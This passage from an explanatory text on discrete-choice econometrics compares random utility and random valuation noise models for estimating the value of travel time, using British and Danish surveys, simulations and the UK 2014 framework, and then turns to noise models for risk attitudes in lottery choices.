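where μ is the scale parameter of the RV model. In RU, the time saved multiplies the difference between value and price. In RV it has no effect once the price per minute is given.

Suppose a traveller values each minute saved at £0.30 and is offered 10 minutes for £2 in one question and 5 minutes for £1 in another. Both offers cost £0.20 a minute. With λ = 1 and μ = 10, both RU and RV predict that the traveller will buy the 10 minutes 73% of the time. For the 5 minutes, RV still predicts 73%, but RU predicts 62%. The net benefit falls from £1 (£3 − £2) to £0.50 (£1.50 − £1) while the noise in RU stays the same size, so the choice becomes less predictable under RU.

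RU suits a traveller who misjudges the overall attractiveness of a trip by about the same amount each time, while RV suits one whose value of a minute varies from question to question. For the second traveller, an error of 5p a minute amounts to 25p on a saving of 5 minutes and £1 on a saving of 20. Ojeda Cabral and colleagues show that noise with constant variance in RV becomes, on the utility scale, noise with a standard deviation proportional to the time saved. If every question offered the same saving, λ(t₁ − t₂) would be constant and the two models would be identical, as in the nature reserve example.

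When the time savings differ, the two models can give different values of time for the same choice frequencies. Suppose 70% of travellers pay 50p to save 5 minutes, or 10p a minute, and 30% pay £6 to save 20 minutes, or 30p a minute. The two percentages are equally far from 50%, so the gaps between value and price must be equal in size and opposite in sign. Under RV the gap is measured per minute, so a minute is worth 20p, halfway between the two prices. Under RU the gap is measured over the whole saving, so a minute is worth 26p, which gives a net benefit of 5 × 16p = 80p for the 5 minutes and a net loss of 20 × 4p = 80p for the 20 minutes. If the prices per minute were swapped, the same percentages would give 14p under RU and still 20p under RV. Which model gives the higher value therefore depends on the design of the survey as well as on the travellers.

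Both models reproduce these two percentages exactly, but a third question could distinguish them. If travellers were offered a 20-minute saving for £4, or 20p a minute, RV predicts that 50% would pay and RU predicts that 78% would. The choice between RU and RV is therefore easier to test than the choice between links in ordinary paired comparisons.

### The two surveys and their results

Ojeda Cabral and colleagues took their data from each country's official study of the value of time and kept only car drivers who were not travelling on business. The British data come from paper questionnaires completed in 1994 and contain 10,598 choices by 1,565 drivers. A 2003 re-analysis of that survey provided the values that the British government was still using when their article appeared. The Danish data come from interviews conducted online or face to face in 2004 and contain 17,020 choices by 2,197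 drivers.

In both surveys, drivers described a recent trip and then answered eight questions, each offering two versions of the trip that differed only in time and cost. The British questionnaire stated the changes, such as "10 minutes shorter than now", while the Danish interview showed the resulting totals. Changes in time went up to 20 minutes in Britain and 60 in Denmark. The boundary values ranged from 1 to 25 pence a minute in Britain and from 2 to 200 kroner an hour in Denmark. Ojeda Cabral and colleagues use an exchange rate of about nine kroner to the pound, which makes the highest Danish boundary value about 37 pence a minute.

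They fitted RU and RV in four versions. The first is linear, as in the formulas above. The second uses logarithms, so that the choice depends on ratios instead of differences. In the logarithmic version of RV, the traveller compares the price of a minute with its value as a ratio:

P(fast) = 1 / (1 + (b/v)^μ).

The logarithmic version of RU compares the total costs of the two trips, with time converted into money. The third version lets the value of time depend on the driver's income and the time and cost of the current trip. The fourth also assumes that the value of time has a lognormal distribution, to account for differences between drivers that these variables do not explain. The results for the last two versions apply to a driver with roughly average income and an average trip.

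| Version | UK, RU (pence a minute) | UK, RV | Denmark, RU (kroner an hour) | Denmark, RV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 4.89 | 3.22 | 37.95 | 20.5 |
| Logarithmic | 3.71 | 2.75 | 18.6 | 18.7 |
| Logarithmic, with income and trip | 5.47 | 3.67 | 45.57 | 29.35 |
| The same, with unexplained differences | 8.61 | 6.72 | 112.08 | 86.45 |

Sampling error is too small to explain most of these differences. In the linear British models, for example, the estimates are 1.67 pence apart, with standard errors of 0.26 and 0.27 pence.

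The Danish logarithmic models are the only pair in which RU and RV agree, but the RU value is uncertain. Ojeda Cabral and colleagues report a coefficient of 31 for the RU model and a value of 18.6 kroner an hour. The two numbers match if the coefficient is in øre (hundredths of a krone) per minute, the unit they use in the later Danish models. But the coefficients in the linear Danish models are in kroner per hour. If that also applies here, the value is 31 kroner an hour, and RU is 1.66 times as high as RV instead of equal to it. Reading the coefficient as kroner per hour fits the pattern in the rest of the table better, but Ojeda Cabral and colleagues treat the pair as a real exception.

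The difference can decide whether a project goes ahead. A road scheme that saves drivers a million hours a year yields benefits of £2.93 million under the linear British RU model and £1.93 million under RV. If the scheme costs £2.5 million a year, it is worthwhile only under RU. Two schemes that differ only in the hours they save would rank the same under either model, because each model applies the same value of time to both schemes. Ojeda Cabral and colleagues cite HS2, the British high-speed railway, as a project whose benefit-cost ratio is sensitive to differences of this size.

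Other findings depend less on the noise model. Higher income goes with a higher value of time in every model. In the third British version, doubling a driver's income raises the value by 21% under RU and 33% under RV. In the fourth, the increases are closer, at 27% and 30%, although RU still gives a value of time 1.28 times as high as RV.

Ojeda Cabral and colleagues leave open why RV gives lower values. The mechanism in the two-question example probably does not explain the British result. RU gave the higher value in that example because the longer saving had the higher price per minute. In the British survey, no change in cost exceeded 300 pence, so a question at the top price of 25 pence a minute could involve at most 12 minutes. The longest savings could appear only at prices of 15 pence a minute or less, which would tend to lower the RU value.

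### How strongly the choices favour random valuation

RV fitted better in all eight comparisons. Fit is usually measured by the log-likelihood, the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that a model assigned to the choices people made. A higher log-likelihood means a better fit. The two models in each comparison have the same number of parameters, so neither has an advantage in flexibility.

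| Version | Advantage of RV in log-likelihood, UK | Denmark |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 176 | 571 |
| Logarithmic | 224 | 159 |
| Logarithmic, with income and trip | 307 | 435 |
| The same, with unexplained differences | 396 | 505 |

These advantages are large compared with the effects of other changes to the models. Adding income, current time and current cost to the British logarithmic RU model raises its log-likelihood by 83, whereas moving the noise from the trips to the valuation raises it by 224 without adding any variable. In both countries, even the linear RV model fits better than the logarithmic RU model, so the fit depends more on where the noise is placed than on whether the traveller compares differences or ratios.

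The improvement per choice is modest. Guessing would give every British choice a probability of 50%. The geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to the observed choices is 52.9% for the linear RU model and 53.8% for linear RV, rising to 55.2% and 57.3% in the fourth version. Both models leave most of the variation unexplained. The first three versions also treat each driver's several answers as independent, so the gaps in log-likelihood somewhat overstate the evidence.

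At a price of 10 pence a minute, the linear British RU model predicts that 41% of drivers will buy a saving of 5 minutes and only 20% a saving of 20 minutes, because a driver who values a minute at 4.89 pence loses more by buying the longer saving. RV predicts 31% for both. Its better fit suggests that drivers' actual choices depended less on the length of the saving than RU predicts.

The logarithmic RU model also differs from RV in predicting that the length of the whole trip affects the choice. For a trip of 60 minutes that costs 440 pence, about the British average, it gives a driver a 36% chance of accepting a saving of 10 minutes for 100 pence. If the trip takes three times as long and costs three times as much, the chance rises to 45%, because the trips with and without the saving differ less in relative terms. The logarithmic RV model gives 27% in both cases.

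Mogens Fosgerau, who worked on the Danish study, reached a similar conclusion with methods that do not specify the shape of the distribution in advance. *Using nonparametrics to specify a model* (Fosgerau, 2007) favours a model in which the valuation is the only source of randomness over one with a fixed valuation and noise added to a linear utility. The earlier *Specification of a Model to Measure the Value of Travel Time Savings* (Fosgerau, 2005) rejects constant marginal utilities of time and money for each of four kinds of public transport, in favour of a model of the logarithm of willingness to pay. The evidence for RV therefore extends beyond car drivers and beyond the versions that Ojeda Cabral and colleagues chose.

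It is still possible that the noise is added to the utilities and that the RU models describe the utilities wrongly. In his doctoral thesis, *The Value of Travel Time Changes*, Ojeda Cabral (2014) found that British drivers became less sensitive to each additional minute and penny as the changes grew larger. Doubling both the time saved and its price would then less than double the utility gap. If the gap grew with the square root of the changes, for instance, it would be 1.4 times as large for 10 minutes at £2 as for 5 minutes at £1. An RU model with curved utilities would predict choice frequencies between those of linear RU and RV, so comparing only those two might favour RV even if the noise on each trip were constant.

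The noise may also lie between the two assumptions, growing with the time saved but less than in proportion. Ojeda Cabral and colleagues compared only the two extremes. They suspect that the common survey design influenced the results, because the pattern is so similar in the two countries. The true value of travel time to the drivers is also unknown, so a better fit cannot show directly which estimate is closer to the truth. The researchers suggest using simulated data to find out.

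### Average values that depend on the tail

The RV estimates also depend on what the noise represents. In the logarithmic British model, 2.75 pence is the price per minute at which drivers choose the faster trip half the time. If the noise consists of errors in answering, 2.75 pence is the value of a minute. But if it reflects real differences between drivers or occasions in what a minute is worth, a cost-benefit analysis should use the average value, which can be much higher.

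In the second case, the choice probabilities describe the distribution of values. The share of values above a price x is the share of choices for the faster trip at that price:

P(value > x) = 1 / (1 + (x/2.75)^0.79).

The exponent 0.79 is the estimated scale parameter μ. According to this formula, 15% of values lie above 25 pence a minute, the highest price in the survey. The survey contains no direct information about how these values are distributed, so the shape of the logistic noise determines that part of the distribution.

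The average value is the area under this curve from zero upwards. At high prices the share is close to (x/2.75)^(−0.79), so the area up to a price M grows in proportion to M^0.21. This increases without limit as M rises, so the average is infinite. Hanemann and Kanninen give the general rule that, for this distribution, the average is the median multiplied by (π/μ)/sin(π/μ) when the scale parameter μ is above 1, and infinite when μ is 1 or below.

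Ojeda Cabral and colleagues avoid the infinite average by cutting the distribution off. They obtain an average of 4.28 pence a minute with a cut-off at 25 pence, and 5.1 with a cut-off at 35 pence. They describe the distribution as censored, a term that Hanemann and Kanninen use for moving all values above the cut-off down to it, but the published averages match truncation, which removes those values. The next table shows both calculations for the logarithmic British model. Its first two truncated averages either match the published ones after rounding or differ slightly, as one would expect from a simulation.

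| Cut-off (pence a minute) | Share of values above it | Average if they are removed | Average if they move down to the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 15% | 4.2 | 7.3 |
| 35 | 12% | 5.1 | 8.6 |
| 100 | 5.5% | 8.6 | 13.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.9% | 21.4 | 30.6 |
| None | 0% | Infinite | Infinite |

All these averages come from one fitted model with a median of 2.75 pence, yet they range more widely than the estimates under RU and RV. The survey choices give no basis for preferring one cut-off above 25 pence to another. The finding that RV gives lower values than RU depends on leaving the noise out of the average, although Ojeda Cabral and colleagues think that counting it is probably correct. In the logarithmic version, RU gives 3.71 pence, which is more than 2.75 but less than 4.28. When income and trip characteristics enter the model, RU gives 5.47 pence, while RV gives 3.67 without the noise,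 4.85 with a cut-off at 25 pence and 5.8 with one at 35.

In the linear RV model, the noise has a standard deviation of about 16 pence a minute, five times the estimated value of travel time, 3.22 pence. If all the noise were counted as preference, 41% of the valuations would be negative, and drivers with those valuations would pay to make the trip longer. The logarithmic model rules out negative values, but its distribution has a very long upper tail.

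The fourth version of the model is a partial answer because it separates lasting differences between drivers from the noise in each choice. A driver who repeatedly buys time at high prices probably values it highly, while one who does so once may have made a mistake. The reported RV value of 6.72 pence a minute includes the lasting differences but not the remaining noise. That noise has a scale parameter of 1.09, so its average effect is finite, but including it would multiply the value by 11, to about 75 pence a minute, three times the highest price anyone faced.

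Even the 6.72 pence average depends partly on the assumed upper tail of the lognormal distribution. The median driver in this model values a minute at 3.63 pence, almost the same as the 3.67 pence in the previous version, so the increase comes from that tail. The 4% or so of drivers with values above 25 pence contribute 27% of the average. In Denmark, the median is 29.35 kroner an hour and the average is 86.45. The 10% of drivers with values above 200 kroner, the highest price in the survey, contribute 57% of the average.

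*Investigating the distribution of the value of travel time savings* (Fosgerau, 2004) found that the data left the top 13% of the distribution unobserved, so the average could not be determined without further information about the travellers. Higher prices in the survey would show more of this tail. Adding background variables made it possible to determine the average. Of 16 candidate distributions, Fosgerau preferred one with an upper limit, which allowed this calculation.

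Hanemann and Kanninen point out that economic theory also imposes a limit, because nobody can pay more than their income. This makes every average finite, but a limit that high still leaves a wide range of possible averages. The median avoids this problem because values far above it don't affect it. But Hanemann and Kanninen compare using the median to a majority vote, in which a project passes if at least half the people would pay its price. The average, multiplied by the number of people, gives the total they would pay, so a few drivers in a great hurry can justify a road that most drivers would not pay for.

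## Simulated travel choices with a known value of time

Nobody knows the true value of time in a real survey, so Ojeda-Cabral and Chorus (2016), in *Value of travel time changes*, simulated choices by travellers who all valued a minute at 10 pence. They generated half of the datasets with a random utility (RU) model, which adds noise to the utility of each trip, and half with a random valuation (RV) model, which adds noise to the value of a minute. They then fitted both models to every dataset.

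Each dataset contains 10,004 choices between a faster, more expensive trip and a slower, cheaper one, each made by a different traveller. The faster trip costs a random amount more, up to 300 pence. It saves 10 minutes in one design, a random time of up to 20 minutes in another, and one of up to 60 minutes in a third. The limits of 20 and 60 minutes match the British and Danish surveys. Ojeda-Cabral and Chorus excluded offers that cost more than 100 pence per minute saved.

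The amount of noise also varied. With almost no noise, both models give the better trip a more than 90% chance of being chosen in over 9,600 of the choices. With moderate noise this holds for 800 to 900 choices, and with high noise for fewer than 70. Three designs, three noise levels and two ways of generating choices make 18 datasets, and fitting both models to each gives 36 fitted models. The table shows the estimated value of a minute, in pence.

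| Time saved | Randomness | RU choices, RU model | RU choices, RV model | RV choices, RU model | RV choices, RV model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10 minutes | Almost none | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| | Moderate | 10.1 | 10.1 | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| | High | 10.8 | 10.8 | 10.8 | 10.8 |
| Up to 20 minutes | Almost none | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| | Moderate | 10.1 | 10.7 | 9.63 | 10.3 |
| | High | 10.5 | 11.3 | 10.1 | 11 |
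| Up to 60 minutes | Almost none | 9.99 | 10 | 9.93 | 9.96 |
| | Moderate | 10.1 | 21 | 7.59 | 9.97 |
| | High | 9.75 | 22.4 | 6.03 | 10.3 |

The correct model always recovers the true value to within sampling error. The wrong model can be off by a factor of two, and its standard errors do not reflect this. Its estimate of 21 pence has a standard error of 0.89, and its estimate of 7.59 pence has a standard error of only 0.12.

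### Where the errors come from

The two models differ by one factor, which is a constant μ in RV but λ(t₁ − t₂) in RU, where it grows with the time saved. When every trip saves 10 minutes, the models coincide, with μ equal to 10λ. The estimates confirm this, with λ at 0.47 and μ at 4.74 when there is almost no randomness.

When the time saved varies, the factor changes the size of the gap but never its sign. If choices have almost no randomness, travellers nearly always accept offers below 10 pence a minute and refuse offers above it, whichever model generated their choices. Fitting either model recovers the price at which their answers switch. The offers include thousands of different prices, so knowing which ones travellers accept is enough to locate the value of a minute. With only a few fixed options, perfectly consistent choices would give only the order of those options.

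With more randomness, the size of the gap matters too. Suppose RU is true with λ = 0.01, and travellers are offered a 40-minute saving at 5 pence a minute and a 5-minute saving at 15 pence a minute. Both prices are 5 pence away from the true value, but the first offer brings a net benefit of 200 pence and the second a net loss of only 25, so 88% of travellers accept the first and 44% accept the second. The RV model ignores the length of the savings. It can fit both the high acceptance of the lower price and the nearly even split over the higher one only if the value of a minute is closer to the higher price, at 13.9 pence.

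If RV is true instead, with μ = 0.2, 73% accept the first offer and 27% the second. Under RU, more than 73% should accept a saving of 40 minutes at a price well below its value. Fitting the RU model therefore gives a lower value of time, 6.1 pence, at which the long saving brings a net benefit of 44 pence and the short one a net loss of 44 pence.

The simulated offers with savings up to 60 minutes have the same imbalance. About half of the savings are longer than 30 minutes, and these all cost less than 10 pence a minute because no trip costs more than 300 pence extra. When savings are limited to 20 minutes, even the longest can cost more than 10 pence a minute, and the errors are much smaller.

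More noise also leaves travellers uncertain at prices far from 10 pence, where the two models differ most on the size of the gap, so the RU estimate for RV choices falls from 7.59 to 6.03. The RV estimate for RU choices rises from 21 to 22.4, which is within sampling error.

These errors are as large as the differences between RU and RV in the real surveys, so a wrong noise model could produce differences of that size. But the simulation doesn't explain why RV usually gave the lower value in the British and Danish data, where it fitted better. In the simulation, whenever RV fits better, its value is at least as high as that of RU. Ojeda-Cabral and Chorus conclude that nobody can predict the direction of the error.

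Ojeda-Cabral and Chorus argue that, even before noise is added, the two models agree on which option is better but not on how much better it is, and that earlier researchers had overlooked this cardinal disagreement. But one can equally describe the disagreement as being about noise, since choice frequencies depend only on the ratio of the gap between the options to the noise. We therefore cannot tell from choice frequencies whether a longer saving at the same price per minute creates a stronger preference or allows a more reliable judgment.

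### Choosing a model by its fit

Ojeda-Cabral and Chorus advise analysts to use whichever model fits better and to trust its estimate of the value of time. This advice works well when one of the two models generated the choices. In all 12 datasets where the time saved varies, that model has the higher log-likelihood, by 33.5 to 489.

The difference in fit does not indicate how far apart the values are. The largest difference, 489, occurs when the choices follow RU, savings go up to 20 minutes and randomness is moderate, but the wrong model still gives 10.7 pence. With RV choices, savings up to 60 minutes and high randomness, the difference in fit is only 75, but the wrong model gives 6.03 pence.

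A greater difficulty is that both models may be wrong about real travellers. Suppose the noise in utility grows with the square root of the time saved, which is between the constant noise of RU and the proportional noise of RV. For the two offers of 40 and 5 minutes, the RV model would then give 12.4 pence and the RU model 7.6, when the true value is 10. Choosing the model that fits better across a whole survey would still leave an error of about the same size.

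Ojeda-Cabral and Chorus also mention a model that divides the utilities by the difference in cost instead of the difference in time, which attaches the noise to the number of minutes a penny is worth. If 73% of travellers accept the first offer and 27% the second, this model gives a value of time of 7.5 pence a minute, compared with 6.1 for RU, 8.7 for logarithmic RV and 10 for linear RV. All four models reproduce the two percentages exactly, so an analyst would need more offers to distinguish between them.

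Ojeda-Cabral and Chorus name two further limits of their study. They simulated only linear models, and they gave every traveller the same value of time. Real travellers value time differently, and the same traveller may value a minute differently depending on the question.

### Values that follow the prices in the survey

Ojeda-Cabral, Hess and Batley (2016), in *Understanding valuation of travel time changes*, tested how much the estimates depend on the questions. They divided 12,230 choices from the 1994 British survey into four groups by the price of a minute. They then fitted the logarithmic RV model to each group separately, with a lognormal distribution for the differences between drivers.

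| Price offered (pence a minute) | Estimated average value of a minute (pence) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 2.89 | 0.25 |
| Over 2, up to 5 | 4.61 | 0.13 |
| Over 5, up to 10 | 8.62 | 1.43 |
| Over 10, up to 25 | 10.89 | 1.19 |
| All prices | 7.04 | 0.50 |

The average is nearly four times as high in the most expensive group as in the cheapest. Differences between the drivers in each group are unlikely to explain this, because most of the 1,804 drivers made choices in all or nearly all of the groups. Fosgerau and Börjesson had earlier found the same pattern with an RU model and attributed it to the model, which ignored differences between people. An RV model that includes these differences shows the same pattern, so the RV estimates still depend on the survey, even though RV fits better than RU.

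Ojeda-Cabral and colleagues conclude that people have different preferences in different settings. The assumed lognormal distribution may also be responsible for the differences between the groups' averages. Each group covers only a narrow range of prices, so its average depends partly on values outside that range, which are determined by the lognormal curve. Models without a lognormal distribution give medians of 2.13, 4.27, 5.20 and 4.68 pence for the four groups. These medians vary less than the averages and stop rising after the third group.

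The size and direction of the time change also had large effects. In the model fitted to all prices, the value of a minute rises almost in proportion to the size of the change, so each minute of a 20-minute change is worth about 1.9 times as much as each minute of a 10-minute change. Drivers also valued time lost much more than time gained. In a version without the lognormal distribution, they would pay 1.27 pence a minute for a faster trip but wanted 9.97 pence a minute to accept a slower one. This ratio of nearly 8 is far larger than the difference between RU and RV in any of the real surveys. The effect of income was more stable, and drivers with higher incomes had a higher value of time in every group.

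### The British framework of 2014

The national studies in Denmark, Sweden and Norway all used the logarithmic version of RV. The UK did the same in its 2014–15 study, its first since 1994. *A framework for capturing heterogeneity, heteroskedasticity, non-linearity, reference dependence and design artefacts* (Hess, Daly and colleagues, 2017) describes the UK model. The analysis included 7,692 travellers, who answered three sets of five questions. One set varied only time and money, another added the reliability of the journey time, and the third added congestion or crowding.

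For the questions about time and money, the researchers compared three noise models. The first added constant noise to the utility of each trip, the second made the noise proportional to the utility of the whole trip, and the third, logarithmic RV, made it proportional to the price of a minute. Logarithmic RV fitted best, but it requires a single price of time. Questions with more attributes do not have one, so the researchers used the second model for the other two sets.

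Under proportional noise, the probability of choosing a trip depends on the ratio of the two trips' costs. Suppose one trip costs £10 and another £11, including the money value of the travel time. With the scale parameter that Hess and colleagues estimated for car commuters' answers about congestion, 63% would choose the cheaper trip. The prediction would still be 63% if the trips cost £20 and £22, whereas constant noise would raise it to 75%. They report that proportional noise fitted better than constant noise in all three sets of questions. But they give no values of time under constant noise, so we can't tell from their article how much the choice of noise model affected the official values.

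The amount of noise could also depend on the order of the questions and on the person answering. When the reliability questions came before the congestion questions, car commuters answered them less consistently and business travellers more consistently. For users of buses, trams and the underground, the model also estimated how much the noise varied from person to person.

Hess and colleagues also corrected for the layout of the survey. In the time-money questions, the underlying value of time for car commuters was multiplied by 0.88 when the cheaper trip was on the left and by 1.13 when it was on the right. For business travellers by car, placing time above cost lowered the value by a similar amount. Taking the geometric mean across the two layouts made the estimate independent of layout, although there is no reason to think either layout better reflects what people would do on a real journey.

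No such average could remove the effect of the size of the time change. In the model, the value of a minute is proportional to the time change raised to the power κ − 1, where

κ = (1 − β_t)/(1 − β_c).

The two β parameters measure how quickly people's sensitivity to another minute or another penny declines as the change grows. For car commuters, β_t is −0.4, meaning that sensitivity to time increases, and β_c is zero, so κ is 1.4. Doubling the time change therefore raises the value of each minute by 32%. The table gives the published values for a change of 10 minutes and the values the same formula implies for 5 and 20 minutes.

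| Purpose of car trip | 5 minutes (£ an hour) | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commuting | 8.9 | 11.7 | 15.4 |
| Business | 14.2 | 16.7 | 19.8 |
| Other | 4.1 | 4.9 | 5.9 |

Cost-benefit analysis needs a single value of time, because two projects that each save 5 minutes should together be worth as much as one that saves 10. The researchers and the Department for Transport chose the value for a 10-minute change. Denmark had also used 10 minutes, Norway 10 for short trips and 15 for long ones, and Sweden 15 and 20. Hess and colleagues call the Swedish figures essentially arbitrary. For British commuters, using 20 minutes instead of 10 would have changed the value by about as much as the smaller gaps between RU and RV in the earlier surveys.

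The averages also depend on how the model describes differences between travellers. Hess and colleagues assumed that the logarithm of the value of time is uniformly distributed, which sets an upper limit, and found that this fitted better than a lognormal distribution. They therefore kept the whole distribution, whereas researchers in Denmark had cut off the tail. Even so, among car commuters with the same income and type of trip, the average value in this model is about 2.6 times the median.

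Some modelling decisions mattered much less. Fitting the car commuters' time-money answers alone, instead of all three sets together, changed the estimated value of time by only 3.4%.

In the answers about congestion, car commuters valued saving a minute in heavy congestion 2.7 times as much as saving one in free-flowing traffic, and people driving for other private purposes valued it 4 times as much. The simple time-money questions did not describe the traffic, so the answers to them may depend on the conditions each person imagined. Hess and colleagues recommend more detailed questions for this reason. The official values nevertheless came from the time-money questions, according to the summary of the Department for Transport's *Provision of market research for value of travel time savings and reliability* (2015).

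A later application shows that the corrections can also depend on one another. In *Using state-of-the-art models in applied work*, Lu, Hess and colleagues (2021) used the British framework to estimate what drivers would pay to use a proposed tunnel in Copenhagen. Proportional noise again fitted better than constant noise. In a basic model, the value of time depended on the size of a change and whether it was a gain or a loss, but these effects disappeared once the model allowed for unexplained differences between people. Lu and colleagues suggest that the small range of time and cost changes in their survey may partly explain this. Some of the apparent gain and loss effects may also have come from differences between people that the basic model left out.

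The UK has since begun to prepare new values. Dekker, Batley and colleagues (2025) delivered a scoping study, *Updating the Value of Travel Time*, to the Department for Transport in March 2025. That October, the department still based its recommended values on the earlier national study (Department for Transport, 2025).

The Department for Transport and National Highways, which runs England's motorways, began a study of road freight in 2019 and received the results in 2023. Existing guidance valued an hour saved by a lorry at the cost of employing its driver, which requires no model of choice. New Department for Transport guidance, planned to take effect in May 2026, instead values heavy goods vehicles' time using choices made in a survey, so these values also depend on a noise model.

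## Risk attitudes inferred from choices between lotteries

Economists also use choices to measure how strongly people dislike risk. They typically ask a person to choose between a certain sum of money and a lottery, such as a 50% chance of $100. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, assigns a utility to each amount of money and values a lottery at the probability-weighted average utility of its outcomes. If each additional dollar adds less utility than the one before, the person is risk-averse and prefers a sure sum to a lottery with the same average payout.

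People also choose inconsistently between lotteries, even when the same question comes up again minutes later, as Wilcox (2011) notes in *Stochastically More Risk Averse*. Expected utility theory alone does not allow for this, so researchers add randomness in two main ways. Additive noise applies the random utility model to the expected utilities of lotteries. Random expected utility instead lets a person's utility of money vary from one occasion to the next, and the person always picks the lottery with the higher expected utility on that occasion.

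### The common ratio problem

The two noise models lead to different conclusions about a well-known experiment in economics. In 1979 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain (A) and an 80% chance of 4,000 (B), and between a 25% chance of 3,000 (C) and a 20% chance of 4,000 (D). The second choice is the first with both probabilities of winning multiplied by 0.25. Multiplying both expected utilities by the same positive number doesn't change which is larger, so anyone who follows expected utility theory and prefers A to B must also prefer C to D. However, 80% chose A and 65% chose D. This pattern is called the common ratio effect, and is one form of the Allais paradox.

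Suppose a person obeys expected utility theory and assigns a utility of 0 to winning nothing, 26 to winning 3,000 pounds and 30 to winning 4,000. A is worth 26 and B is worth 0.8 × 30 = 24, a gap of 2. C is worth 0.25 × 26 = 6.5 and D is worth 0.2 × 30 = 6, a gap of 0.5. If logistic noise with a scale of 1 is added to each gap, the person chooses A over B 88% of the time but C over D only 62% of the time. An experimenter who expected these two percentages to be equal would wrongly conclude that the person violates the theory.

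Under random expected utility, the share choosing A equals the share choosing C. If the utility of 4,000 pounds is fixed at 30 and the utility of 3,000 pounds varies, a person chooses A whenever the utility of 3,000 pounds exceeds 24. The person chooses C whenever a quarter of that utility exceeds 6, which is the same condition. The noise in a lottery's value grows with its probability of winning, much as the noise in the random valuation model of travel time grows with the time saved.

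Additive noise can explain a fall from 88% choosing A to 62% choosing C, because the utility gap in the second choice is a quarter of the gap in the first. For one person, however, it can never take the share below 50%, because the smaller gap is still positive. If 80% choose A, a logistic link implies a gap of 1.39 and predicts that 59% will choose C. A normal link predicts 58% and a Cauchy link 61%. Kahneman and Tversky observed 35%. Changing the shape of the noise therefore moves the prediction by only about three percentage points, while placing the noise in the utility of money instead of the lotteries raises it from about 60% to 80%.

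### Mistakes or changing tastes

In *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) argue that random expected utility is the better way to make expected utility theory random. They rely on Gul and Pesendorfer (2006), who derived the model from an axiom called Linearity. It requires choice frequencies to stay the same when a researcher mixes both lotteries with a third in the same proportions. Mixing A and B with a 75% chance of winning nothing produces C and D, so Kahneman and Tversky's subjects violated Linearity. Researchers who assume additive noise give up Linearity before looking at the data.

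Additive noise also predicts too many obvious mistakes. If $100 has a utility of 10, a 51% chance of $100 is only 0.1 better than a 50% chance, and the logistic link predicts that people will take the worse lottery 47.5% of the time. Random expected utility predicts that they never will. Wilcox reports that people rarely make such choices. He treats these pairs separately and assumes that people occasionally answer at random, whatever the question. Random expected utility also needs an allowance for random answers, because a single such mistake would otherwise refute it.

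The case against additive noise is weaker if the noise represents errors. Each lottery receives its own random term, so a person's momentary ranking of all lotteries almost never obeys expected utility theory, which Echenique and Tserenjigmid count as a defect. But someone who wants to maximise expected utility and sometimes misjudges lotteries would also produce such rankings, and would probably accept correction. Random expected utility instead describes a person who evaluates every lottery correctly but whose taste for money changes. A person who chooses A over B 88% of the time and C over D 62% of the time might make errors of constant size, or might really prefer A to B more often than C to D. We cannot tell which from the two frequencies alone.

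### When more risk aversion predicts more gambling

Researchers usually summarise a person's attitude to risk in one number, the coefficient of relative risk aversion. With a coefficient ω, the utility of z dollars is

u(z) = z^(1−ω) / (1 − ω),

or the logarithm of z if ω is 1. A coefficient of 0 means that the person cares only about the average payout, and a higher coefficient means a stronger dislike of risk. Someone with a higher coefficient should therefore choose risky lotteries less often.

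Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, show that additive noise breaks this rule. They use a choice between $5 for certain and a gamble that pays $60 with probability 0.1 and $1 otherwise. A person with a coefficient of about 0.19 is indifferent, and anyone with a higher coefficient prefers the $5. For increasing values of the coefficient, the table's second column gives the certain amount that is as good as the gamble, and the last three columns give the probability of choosing the gamble under additive noise and two alternatives.

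| Coefficient | Sure sum as good as the gamble | Utility of gamble minus utility of $5 | Additive noise | Contextual utility | Random coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $6.90 | 1.90 | 87% | 54% | 59% |
| 0.5 | $2.80 | −1.12 | 25% | 40% | 35% |
| 0.75 | $1.93 | −1.27 | 22% | 29% | 24% |
| 1 | $1.51 | −1.20 | 23% | 19% | 16% |
| 2 | $1.11 | −0.70 | 33% | 3% | 3% |
| 5 | $1.03 | −0.22 | 44% | 1% | Below 0.1% |

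(The scale parameter is 1 for additive noise, 5 for contextual utility and 2 for the random coefficient, so only the direction of change within each column is meaningful.)

As the coefficient rises, the gamble is worth less to the person, but under additive noise the probability of choosing it falls only until the coefficient reaches about 0.75 and then rises towards 50%. This happens because a higher coefficient makes the utility curve flatter at every amount above $1, which brings the utilities of any two such amounts closer together. The noise stays the same size, so it eventually outweighs the difference. A person who would give up almost $4 to avoid the gamble then appears almost indifferent to it.

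If someone takes the gamble 33% of the time, a researcher cannot tell from this question alone whether the coefficient is 0.32 or 2. The curve turns at a lower coefficient when the stakes are larger, falling from 0.75 to about a third if every payoff is multiplied by 100. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that the turning point approaches the point of indifference as the payoffs grow. They also prove that additive noise with constant variance, whatever its shape, produces a turning point for every pair of gambles that risk aversion can order.

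Apesteguia and Ballester re-analysed an experiment that Steffen Andersen and colleagues ran with 253 people. The average estimated coefficient of risk aversion was 0.66 with additive noise and 0.75 with noise on the coefficient itself. A person with the first coefficient would value an even chance of $10 or $100 at about $39, and a person with the second at about $37. Among the most risk-averse people, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87, which imply values of about $24 and $19 for the same lottery. Apesteguia and Ballester call the lower estimates biased. The estimates differ in the direction their theory predicts, but nobody knows the subjects' true coefficients. The two models gave almost the same estimates of impatience, 0.27 and 0.26, from choices between earlier and later payments.

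### Rescaling the gap or randomising the coefficient

Wilcox traces the problem to the arbitrary unit of utility. In 1964 John Pratt proved that greater risk aversion corresponds to a higher ratio of utility differences. For outcomes of $1, $5 and $60, the ratio is

(u(5) − u(1)) / (u(60) − u(1)),

which rises from 0.07 at a coefficient of 0 to 0.39 at 1 and 0.81 at 2. Pratt's theorem says nothing about the size of the differences themselves, which depend on the unit in which one writes each person's utility. Additive noise with the same variance for everyone treats those units as comparable between people.

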